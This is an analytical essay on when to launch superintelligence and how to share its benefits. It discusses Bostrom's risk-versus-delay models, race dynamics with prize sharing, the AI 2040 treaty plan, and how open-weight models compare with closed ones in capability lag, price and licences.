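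He sums up the policy of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause once it arrives is about nine months. If the developer could have AGI immediately, the best policy in the model would be to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years with the finished system.

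This result depends on the burst of progress, whose size he assumes. It also requires that someone can pause. A leading developer can wait only until a competitor catches up, and he notes that any such lead is now a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would outlast it unless the competitors paused too. Clark notes in *Import AI 445*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research, that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, which hurts if you grab too early and hurts more if you grab too late.

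Bostrom would let safety tests guide the timing, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails. But the tests he models can rarely tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and they are useless if the people in charge ignore the results. He is also wary of government-imposed pauses, which could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. Those worries apply to any long international pause, including the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, though he grants that strict verification could reduce some of them.

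### Priority for the worse off

People differ in how long they can wait, and these differences are lost in an average. A very old person may not survive a five-year pause, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

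A prioritarian view gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, so their interest in speed counts for more and the best launch date moves earlier. This applies to poor countries too, because people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger and young people can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, but the gap in remaining years is much narrower, according to Bostrom.

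He considers a view that would reverse this conclusion. On this view, a human life is complete at about seventy, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. A failed launch would deprive young people of the years that matter most, while the old would have little at stake either way. The young would then get priority, so the best launch date would be significantly later.

Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left. It is weaker evidence that people would value extra centuries, since someone can treasure life at 85 without thinking it a tragedy to die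 at 300 instead of 1,400.

His argument for speed on behalf of the poor has a bigger gap: it assumes that they will get the treatment.

### When success reaches only some people

In each of Bostrom's models, a successful launch immediately lowers everyone's risk of death. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country and participants in the launch might gain more than others, but leaves this outside the paper's scope. Elsewhere in the paper, though, he doubts that AI just short of AGI would soon reduce death rates, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. Superintelligence might shorten the research, but people in poor countries would still need someone to make and deliver the treatments.

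A LessWrong user called smith sfu ca objected that rich people or powerful countries might keep life extension for themselves. In the commenter's example, only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live to 1,400. Humanity's average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the acceptable risk in the first model would fall from 97 per cent to about one in 80,000.

A less extreme example, which is not in Bostrom's paper, shows how the threshold depends on access. Let *f* be the share of people who get the long life if the launch succeeds, and suppose that everyone else still has 40 years. The average person gains when

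(1 − *x*)(1,400*f* + 40(1 − *f*)) > 40,

which simplifies to *x* < 34*f*/(1 + 34*f*).

| Share who get the long life | Average remaining life if the launch succeeds | Highest risk at which the average person gains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 10% | 176 years | 77% |
| 1% | 54 years | 25% |
| 0.1% | 41 years | 3% |

At risk *x*, an excluded person's expected life is 40(1 − *x*) years, so any risk above zero shortens it. If the risk is 10 per cent and the treatment reaches a tenth of humanity, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 158, but for nine people in ten it falls from 40 to 36. At the survey's mean risk of 14.4 per cent, the average would rise even if only about one person in 200 got the long life. A funder can therefore learn very little from the average about whether a launch would be good for most people.

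You could also read *f* as the chance that superintelligence cures ageing for everyone. The average would be the same, but nobody would know in advance that they would miss out. When access depends on income or nationality, many people can already guess whether they will get it.

The people who run a project can usually expect to be among the lucky ones, so their threshold stays near 97 per cent, while the threshold for people the project excludes is zero. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found a related conflict between humanity's interests and those of the people deciding. In that model, humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

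Giving priority to the worse off doesn't necessarily rule out a launch that benefits only a few. If the risk is 10 per cent and the treatment reaches 1 per cent of people, the losses of the excluded outweigh the gains only if each year they lose counts for more than three times as much as a year the others gain. If the treatment reaches 10 per cent of people, each lost year must count for more than 34 times as much, because those treated gain so many years. Many prioritarians would approve that launch. To reject it, one has to hold that people shouldn't have to bear a risk for nothing in return, which is the premise of the argument from imposed risk. The excluded are like someone who undergoes a dangerous operation so that another patient can recover, so the surgery analogy doesn't fit them either.

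Far fewer than 1,400 extra years of life would compensate excluded people for the risk. By the same break-even calculation as for the girl in Azerbaijan, an excluded person with 40 years left to live would need a successful launch to add 4.4 years if the risk is 10 per cent, or ten years if it is 20 per cent. Better treatment of ordinary diseases might achieve this, but people who have to wait for it would need larger gains, since some of them will die first. Anyone who uses Bostrom's argument to justify a fast transition should therefore have good reason to expect gains of this size for the people the technology reaches last.

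### Bostrom's critics and his replies

Some commenters on LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, objected to its moral starting point. One of them, habryka, compared it to advising someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others die. Earlier generations, habryka added, could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside others. He also said that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries.

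This is a fair defence of studying the view, and counting every living person equally is more inclusive than most national policy. But habryka also complained that the paper often leaves out its qualifications. For instance, it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future generations don't matter.

Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. On children, Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from a faster transition. He had argued in the paper that the two concerns might roughly cancel out. But the two concerns are not symmetrical when the risk is extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having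 children, which doesn't help if everyone dies.

Kulveit also said that the analysis ignores the patient's right to decide. Bostrom answered that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. The mathematician Olle Häggström objected that the calculation never mentions consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a project should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the example where a tenth of humanity gets the long life, nine voters in ten would have a selfish reason to refuse. A developer who needed a majority would have to make a believable promise of something worthwhile to most of the world.

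Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would be just as good as a 97 per cent chance of extinction. Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, and doesn't make such a risk acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, and that some egalitarians would object to such unequal outcomes. Their objection also applies to a launch that succeeds but gives long life to only a few.

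Outcomes could also be worse than death. The user cousin_it worried that whoever controls superintelligence might keep everybody else in permanent servitude. Others replied that the powerful would have no economic need for servants if machines did everything better, but cousin_it thought the powerful might want to dominate people anyway. The paper's models leave out this possibility. Including it would make the excluded worse off than the example above suggests, because they could lose the lives they have now even if the launch goes as its makers intend.

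Several readers asked why the paper treats superintelligence as the only way to avoid an early death. One complained that it never estimates how likely other medical breakthroughs are, although they would change the result. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would be a good reason to wait longer, but he thought that longevity research had been slow and that few people would accept cryonics. He writes in the paper that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk could be minimal, since most people now alive could expect to live that long.

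Commenters also disagreed about whether delay harms anyone. One argued that a government that slows AI, and with it a cure for cancer, harms the patients who die in the meantime. Another replied that the disease harms those patients, while the delay only means they miss a benefit. The first then compared the government to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. That comparison partly fits a ban, but not a developer that chooses to launch later, because nobody is forcibly preventing a rescue. A developer that does launch exposes people to a danger they would not otherwise have faced.

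### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's best-known earlier argument about delay, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), leads to nearly the opposite policy. He estimated how many people could live in our galactic supercluster if humanity colonised it. Even on his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. But the argument favours survival over speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the possible total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

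This is an impersonal view, which counts the lives that could exist as well as those that do. In the same essay, Bostrom observed that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against the danger of those people dying of old age before the benefits arrive. The 2026 paper develops this second view.

The impersonal view gives a project little direct reason to share. People alive today are a tiny fraction of everyone who might ever live, so whether a treatment reaches Malawi in the first year or the fiftieth barely affects the total. Someone who held this view strictly would accept decades of unequal access in return for a very small gain in safety. Sharing would matter mainly through its effect on risk. A credible promise of a share might give other countries less reason to race, but publishing a dangerous model might help someone cause a catastrophe. An important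 exception is a small group keeping control of the technology for ever, which could count as an existential risk because Bostrom's definition includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential.

Most people probably care about both the living and the unborn, and even a little concern for later generations greatly changes the best time to launch. One LessWrong commenter reran Bostrom's second model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. (The commenter also found a misprint in Bostrom's table: with a 95 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress a year, the wait should be about 31 years, not 14.) With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. If safety research delays a launch that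 long, a developer can use those years to prepare clinics and train health workers without adding to the delay.

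## Dividing effort between speed and inclusion

A developer has little reason not to prepare clinics when doing so adds no delay. The choice is harder for a developer with only one year to assign. Telling that developer to put "equal effort" into speed and inclusion doesn't settle how to use the year, because people mean different things by "equal effort".

### What "equal effort" could mean

The plainest meaning of equal effort is equal spending, with every dollar or hour spent on reaching launch matched by one spent on inclusive distribution. Outsiders can check a budget, and a developer that has to spend the money now can't keep postponing distribution. The policy wishlist in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* includes a milder rule of this type, which would require a company to use, for example, 80 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and only 20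 per cent for research and development.

A company could meet that quota entirely with customers in rich countries. Many costs also belong under both headings. OpenAI's work to make its models cheaper to run served both aims, so it could be counted under either. A more serious problem is that an even split ignores what each job costs. If the system is cheap to spread, most of the distribution money is wasted, and people die waiting for a launch that the money could have brought forward.

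Equal effort could instead mean equal standing, so that neither aim would automatically win when the two conflict. A manager who wanted to launch before the system worked in Hausa or Bengali would have to justify that as fully as one who wanted to hold the launch back. This fits the view that everyone is owed a share, because finding a more exciting use for the money doesn't cancel a debt. It also covers choices that never appear in a budget, such as which phones the system will run on. But the principle doesn't specify how much delay an improvement in access is worth, so a great deal depends on who decides. If the developer's staff decide, most of them will have an access lag close to zero.

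An economist would put each extra unit of effort wherever it does the most good. By this rule, the split is right when moving an engineer either way would gain nothing, which might happen with 5 per cent of staff working on distribution or with 60 per cent. The first few people on a neglected task usually achieve more than the hundredth person on a crowded one, so the rule seldom leaves either speed or inclusion without staff. Its weakness is that the developer both makes the estimates and profits from an early launch. A rule based only on total benefit can also put the same people last every time, since they are often the most expensive to reach.

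The best of these rules for setting a budget is to put effort where it does the most good, because effort matters only for what it achieves. Equal standing is more useful for resolving the conflicts that remain, as long as someone outside the project has a vote on them. A fixed share of spending makes sense mainly when nobody trusts the developer's estimates.

Developers could perhaps build the system and leave states to distribute it. States already run clinics and schools and can tax those who gain most, so this division of labour may put effort where it does the most good. It could even satisfy equal spending, if one counts everyone's budget together. It does worse on equal standing, because the developer's choices of price, language and hardware determine much of the access lag before any health ministry gets involved.

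Governments also can't be relied on to share benefits across borders. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, and governments have stronger incentives to deal with the resulting inequality at home than abroad. Even if a developer's home government looks after its own citizens, the developer can't assume that anyone is looking after people in other countries. Some developers have accepted this responsibility themselves. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter.

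### An exchange rate between launch date and access lag

To put effort where it does the most good, a developer has to compare launching a year earlier with shortening others' wait for the benefits after launch by a year. An example with illustrative numbers shows how much one is worth relative to the other.

Suppose half the world gets life-saving benefits at launch and the other half waits ten years. About 62 million people die each year, or 31 million in each half if their death rates are the same. Cutting the wait from ten years to five would therefore save 155 million lives (5 × 31 million). An earlier launch helps both halves, so it saves 62 million lives for each year gained, and launching two and a half years earlier would save the same 155 million.

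More generally, if a share *s* of the world has to wait, shortening that wait by *c* years is worth as much as launching *s* × *c* years earlier. Work on access that delays the launch by *d* years saves lives on balance when *s* × *c* is greater than *d*. The developer with one year to assign would have to shorten the wait by more than two years if half the world were waiting, or by more than ten if only a tenth were.

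The two options save the same number of lives, but they save different people. The earlier launch saves about 78 million people in each half, and the shorter wait saves 155 million, all in the half that would otherwise come last. Someone who gives priority to the worse off should therefore prefer the shorter wait. People in the first half, who probably include the developer's staff and investors, gain only from the earlier launch.

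The comparison assumes that death rates are equal and that hurrying does not lengthen the wait, but either assumption may be wrong. If death rates differ, *s* should be the waiting group's share of the deaths that the technology could prevent. If that share were two-thirds, cutting the wait by five years would save as many lives as launching 3.3 years earlier. Launching two and a half years early would save no lives on balance if the lack of preparation added five years to half the world's wait.

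The comparison is most sensitive to the risk of the launch. The 155 million lives are about 2 per cent of the world's population, so if hurrying adds two percentage points to the chance that the launch kills everyone, it cancels the expected gain. The calculation also assumes that the technology would prevent every death. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths in each half, the exchange rate would stay the same, because both options would save a tenth as many people, but an extra risk of just 0.2 percentage points would cancel the gain from launching early.

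### Build first, share later

A developer might prefer to avoid the trade-off by concentrating on launch and sharing the proceeds afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues give the best argument for this, which is that growth makes sharing more affordable. They imagine giving every person $40,000 a year. With the population of 2018, that would cost about $304 trillion a year, nearly four times world output in 2017. If the economy doubled six times, the same payments would take only 5 per cent of it. At the past century's pace, six doublings of output per person would take about two hundred years, but they cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that after human-level AI the economy might double every year or even every month.

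Bostrom and colleagues call the standard they draw from this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny positive quantity. Under this standard, society should satisfy any value that would take only a very small fraction of its resources and that hardly anyone opposes except because of the cost. Their examples include a basic income for everyone and help for wild animals.

Epsilon-magnanimity is one of three standards they propose for allocating the gains. Another is universal benefit, the share owed to everyone exposed to the risk. The third is continuity, which is meant to preserve order and to limit two kinds of upheaval, concentration and permutation. Concentration means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal. In the extreme case, one person or country owns everything. Permutation means that people's future positions become less related to their present ones.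 A lottery that made a few poor people rich and a few rich people poor would produce permutation without making the world more equal.

They arrive at these standards by asking how the arrival of superintelligence should change a person's views, whatever those views were to begin with, rather than by starting from a single moral theory. Someone who gives global equality little weight today should give a guaranteed minimum more weight when it costs almost nothing. This method indicates the direction in which views should change but not how far, so it can't settle how large a share anyone should get. The standards also include speed. They want progress to be fast enough for people now alive to enjoy it, and they define this partly by whether useful products become widely available in good time.

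Building first is risky because the people who hold the technology may no longer need anyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even from wider elites. Trammell and Ho (2026) describe the economic side of this risk in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because employers needed healthy and literate workers, who could then organise and strike. If machines do all the work, striking gives people no leverage, and a state or company loses nothing when it stops paying them.

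Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour it doesn't value highly, especially the elderly, and this could continue. But retired people can vote, and most citizens expect to become old. A farmer in Malawi has no vote in the country where the developer is based, and few voters there expect to be in the farmer's position. The developer's fellow citizens therefore have more reason to expect transfers than the people who would wait longest for the benefits.

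The commitment to share has to come before launch, while other people still have something to bargain with and no one knows who will win. Bostrom and colleagues apply this to power as well as money. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives and a nine-in-ten chance of controlling none, which gives them a reason to agree early on rights that the winner can't take away.

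A developer can set the exact percentage later, since a modest share of a vast fortune may be enough. But it should decide what will trigger the payments and who can compel it to pay before it has the fortune, because afterwards it may have no reason to let anyone compel it. Even if the developer keeps its word, postponing the sharing means more people die, and in the example above each extra year of waiting adds 31 million deaths.

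### Sharing the prize to slow the race

So far, speeding up the launch and sharing the benefits have competed for the same staff. A promise to share could also change the launch date by making it less important to come first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) analyzes this effect for two racers assumed to be identical, such as the United States and China.

Whichever racer deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and yields a prize worth *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each racer *D*. Longer safety research raises *π*. The expected payoffs are

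winner: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

loser: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The term for catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. A racer who believes that the other is about to deploy faces the danger either way, so the term drops out when it compares winning with losing. If *S* is less than a half, going first is better whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Since *D* doesn't appear, the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter the racers. Tan expects that a limited disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, though many people hope it would serve as a warning.

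In a made-up example, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and each racer would lose 100 in a catastrophe.

| Condition | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and each racer would rather deploy than lose | 11 |
| Winner takes all, and the winner expects to gain overall | 22 |
| The two racers together expect to gain | 33 |
| The loser gets a third, and each racer would rather deploy than lose | 33 |

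When the prize is worth between 11 and 22, a racer deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed, because coming second would be worse still. Tan calls this the "suicide region". Promising the loser a third of the prize removes it, and neither racer rushes until deployment is worthwhile for the two of them together. The share required is

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*),

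which approaches a half as the catastrophe gets worse. If it cost each racer 1,000 instead of 100, the loser would need 48 per cent.

Tan recommends erring towards too large a share, because the losses from a late launch are "recoverable and finite". But the deaths of people who are waiting are not recoverable, and the model has no term for them. Its social cost also includes only the two racers, although a catastrophe would hit everyone else as well.

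The result that the size of the danger doesn't matter depends on each racer expecting the other to go ahead. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which looked at the stage before a race begins and found that both sides may hold back if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the first mover's gain.

Sharing also does not deter a developer from racing if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In the example, suppose a developer believes that its system is 90 per cent safe and the other's only 80 per cent. Going first lowers the expected loss from catastrophe from 20 to 10, which is enough on its own to justify deployment, so the developer would go ahead for any prize, even one split equally. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and notes that the heads of several leading laboratories have justified racing in much this way.

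Sharing the prize with the rest of the world slows the race less than sharing it with the loser. Tan doesn't consider the case where the winner must give a fraction of the prize to the rest of the world and nothing to the loser, but the same algebra shows that in the example the winner would have to give away two-thirds to slow the race as much as a one-third share for the loser does. This is because gifts to outsiders make winning less attractive without making losing easier to bear. The obligation would also have to bind whoever won, since one company's promise to give to the poor doesn't change its competitor's incentives. A fund that paid everyone on earth equally would slow the race a little more than one that excluded the loser, because some of the money would go to the losing country.

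Tan's second remedy is to make the winner post a large deposit in advance and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region on its own, the deposit would have to be twice what each racer would lose in the catastrophe. No one could post that much against global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. Inspections that let the racers see each other's progress would calm the race in the early years, but they might set off a sprint near the end, when the racer behind sees that it is about to lose. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a shared prize.

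### The proposal to wait until 2040

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for such inspections. It explicitly presents itself as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China hadn't agreed to delay it.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies publish their research methods. Both countries then raise a limit on AI capability at the same rate, and the resulting systems are available to everyone in the world. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI as capable as the best human experts and use it for alignment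 research.

Kokotajlo's case for spreading the technology is partly about the order in which AI takes over jobs. In the interview, he said it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other people's work first and their own last. Instead they are starting with AI research, which widens the gap between the AI they have and what the public can use. He expects other companies and countries to catch up by themselves once research is public and nobody is allowed to race ahead.

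Whether ten years is too long to wait depends mainly on how dangerous an early launch would be. If 2.5 per cent of people died each year, as Bostrom assumes in his timing models, about 22 per cent of those now alive would die during the wait. If a launch in 2030 had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, a delay that brought the risk below about 36 per cent would save lives on balance. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 per cent, well below that threshold. But if the risk in 2030 were below 22 per cent, even a perfectly safe launch in 2040 would leave fewer of today's people alive than a launch in 2030. The scenario reduces deaths during the wait by having AI cure diseases in the meantime, and Alexander hopes for a cancer cure by 2035.

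People outside the two leading countries would gain materially but have little say. Alexander describes the other governments as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and part of the wealth. He adds that this isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI, and calls it "a nice gesture". The leading countries could therefore easily withdraw it. The plan shares income mainly through a "citizen's dividend", which grows from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The unofficial *A short summary of AI 2040* presents it as America's answer to unemployment at home. According to a footnote that a reader quotes below the announcement, the average human becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, but an average can rise that much while many people get nothing.

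Spreading power also creates safety risks. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the world would accumulate computing power and a stock of banned techniques during Plan A's pause. If the deal failed, AI could then improve itself faster than if there had never been a pause, and more companies and countries would be able to start the process. The plan tries to ensure that the new computers wouldn't outlast the deal. China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, so that each could easily lose them to the other.

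*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without agreed rules for settling disputes. The plan has no such rules, and in one episode the American president and Xi Jinping bargain and shout at each other until they agree to ban a technique. The critic also doubts that other democracies would get real influence, because China would object to being outvoted, and warns that inspectors with access to the data centres could read almost everything people do with AI. Kokotajlo answered that muddling through with open research would still be better than the present race, and he invited proposals for a better institution. He also said the plan could work with much more private use of AI and without its ban on releasing the weights of the most advanced models. As written, though, the plan does more to share AI's products than to give the rest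 of the world a say in decisions.

Others would go further and stop AI development. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict the publication of AI research, fearing that someone would find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One co-author conceded that a full halt was a serious option and might even be better than their own plan. They did not choose it mainly because treaties tend to fall apart, and they would rather use the time they have to make AI safe.

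Their own treaty might not last either. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites their estimate of a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. He reports that they give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, while the summary of Kokotajlo's interview puts the chance at 5 to 20 per cent. A funder therefore can't count on a treaty to provide the time for inclusion.

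One of the authors' interim proposals, which wouldn't have to wait for China, is to limit the gap between the AI that a company's own staff use and the AI it offers everyone else. Even the critic who doubts that the plan is a deal supports this. A company that followed the rule could still move quickly, but it would have to give the public better AI as its own improved.

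## Choosing between closed access, open weights and full openness

A company that gives the public better AI as its own models improve still has to choose how to release it. Suppose the health ministry of a poor country wants AI to advise nurses in rural clinics. It could pay to use a closed model, download an open-weight one, or build on a fully open one. The table shows roughly what the ministry would get in each case.

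| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best the developer sells | Some months behind the best | Probably further behind |
| Price | The developer decides | Rival hosts compete, if the licence lets them | Rival hosts compete |
| Freedom to adapt | Only what the developer offers | The ministry can retrain the model | It can also change the training data |
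| Privacy | Patients' data go to the developer | Data can stay with the ministry | Data can stay with the ministry |
| If the developer withdraws | The service stops | The ministry keeps its copy | It keeps its copy, and others can build the next version |

### The capability lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model. It measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the scores. If it had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would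 be six months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, to find when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open-weight model. Figures for the day of release therefore understate the lag that users typically experience. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

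Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) included some non-public tests when it evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the frontier, while the developer's own results suggested two months. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

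The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven for cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly equals the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of work in a computer terminal. But on a test of rebuilding whole programs, it scores 31.5 against a closed model's 65, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the launch, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). None of CAISI's tests covers medical advice in any language, so the ministry would have to run its own tests in Hausa.

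All these figures compare publicly available models. Laboratories have new models before they release them, and Epoch notes that they sometimes hold back their most capable ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model that trails the public frontier by four months trails the internal one by seven. The additional gap hardly matters to a ministry that couldn't buy the internal model anyway, but it matters a great deal to anyone worried about the company's power.

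If progress speeds up, the gap in ability between open and closed models can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. If that length doubles every *T* months, closed models that are *L* months ahead can handle tasks 2 to the power *L*/*T* times as long. Mozilla estimates that closed models double their task length every 5.5 months and that open ones trail by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. With the same lag and progress twice as fast, the ratio would be about three. If task length doubled every month, it would be about 21.

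Mozilla also estimates that open models are improving faster than closed ones, doubling their task length every 3.9 months. At the estimated rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Epoch's figures don't show the lag shrinking.

For someone waiting for a treatment, the length of the wait matters most. If half the world could use only open-weight models, a four-month lag behind closed models would lead to as many deaths as launching two months later for everyone. That harm is modest compared with the harm from the decade that some people might otherwise wait. But during a Singularity, four months could give the owners of the closed model a lead that nobody else could challenge.

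### What happened to prices in 2026

Mozilla makes the open-source browser Firefox and argues for open AI. Its September report found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on Artificial Analysis' main index and cost 60 per cent as much. Eight weeks later, Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) reported almost the opposite. Village sells a data product and used the study to advertise it, though it has no obvious stake in whether closed or open models win.

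Village took 201 budgets per task, ranging from 1 per cent to three times the cost of using GPT-5, and found the most capable model that each could buy. An open-weight model was the best buy at 41 per cent of budgets in June, but at only 3 per cent by 31 October. In June, DeepSeek V4 Flash alone was the best buy at nearly a third of budgets. OpenAI then released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, which became the best buys at most of those budgets.

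Both findings can be true. Mozilla compared the best open model with the most capable closed ones, which are expensive. Village also counted the closed companies' cheaper models, the ones a ministry with little money would consider. Most of the change also came after Mozilla finished its comparison. Village suggests that closed companies can train small models on the outputs of their own best ones and run them more cheaply because they have so many customers, but it hasn't tested these explanations.

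CAISI's evaluation comes closest to an independent comparison of models with similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. CAISI counted the full cost of tasks that both models solved, which list prices don't show. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a user sent, but less for each token the model wrote. An American agency had no reason to flatter a Chinese model, so the result is fairly credible. But it dates from April, before the cheaper OpenAI models appeared.

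*Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a more recent automated analysis of 358 models, found in November that the median closed model's list price was 5.6 times the median open model's, with no clear change in the ratio since 2023. This figure needs more caution, since the analysis compared prices per token without accounting for differences in quality, and a small open model can be cheap because it can't do much.

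Open developers' prices moved in both directions during the year. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in the list price of an open model. In October Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro a third below its predecessor. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it still costs as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, though half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest open-weight model is therefore no longer necessarily cheaper than closed models.

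Village's result looks better for open models when budgets are very small, as a poor country's may well be. When Village widened the range of budgets in both directions, the open share rose from 3 to 16 per cent, because very small open models are the best value for people who can spend almost nothing. Its figures also assume that customers pay someone else to run the model, and an organisation with its own machines may pay less.

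Open models may save money even for people who never use them. Business customers told a conference that open models and cheaper closed ones were both helping them control costs, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. In Village's history since 2024, each strong, cheap open release has taken a large part of the market's best buys, and closed companies have responded with cheaper models within about a quarter. If open developers gave up, closed companies would have less reason to release those cheaper models.

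### What the licences allow

Open-weight models are free to download, but users must accept a licence. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build a family of fully open models, sorts these licences by their conditions. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute a model if they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek uses MIT, while Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache.

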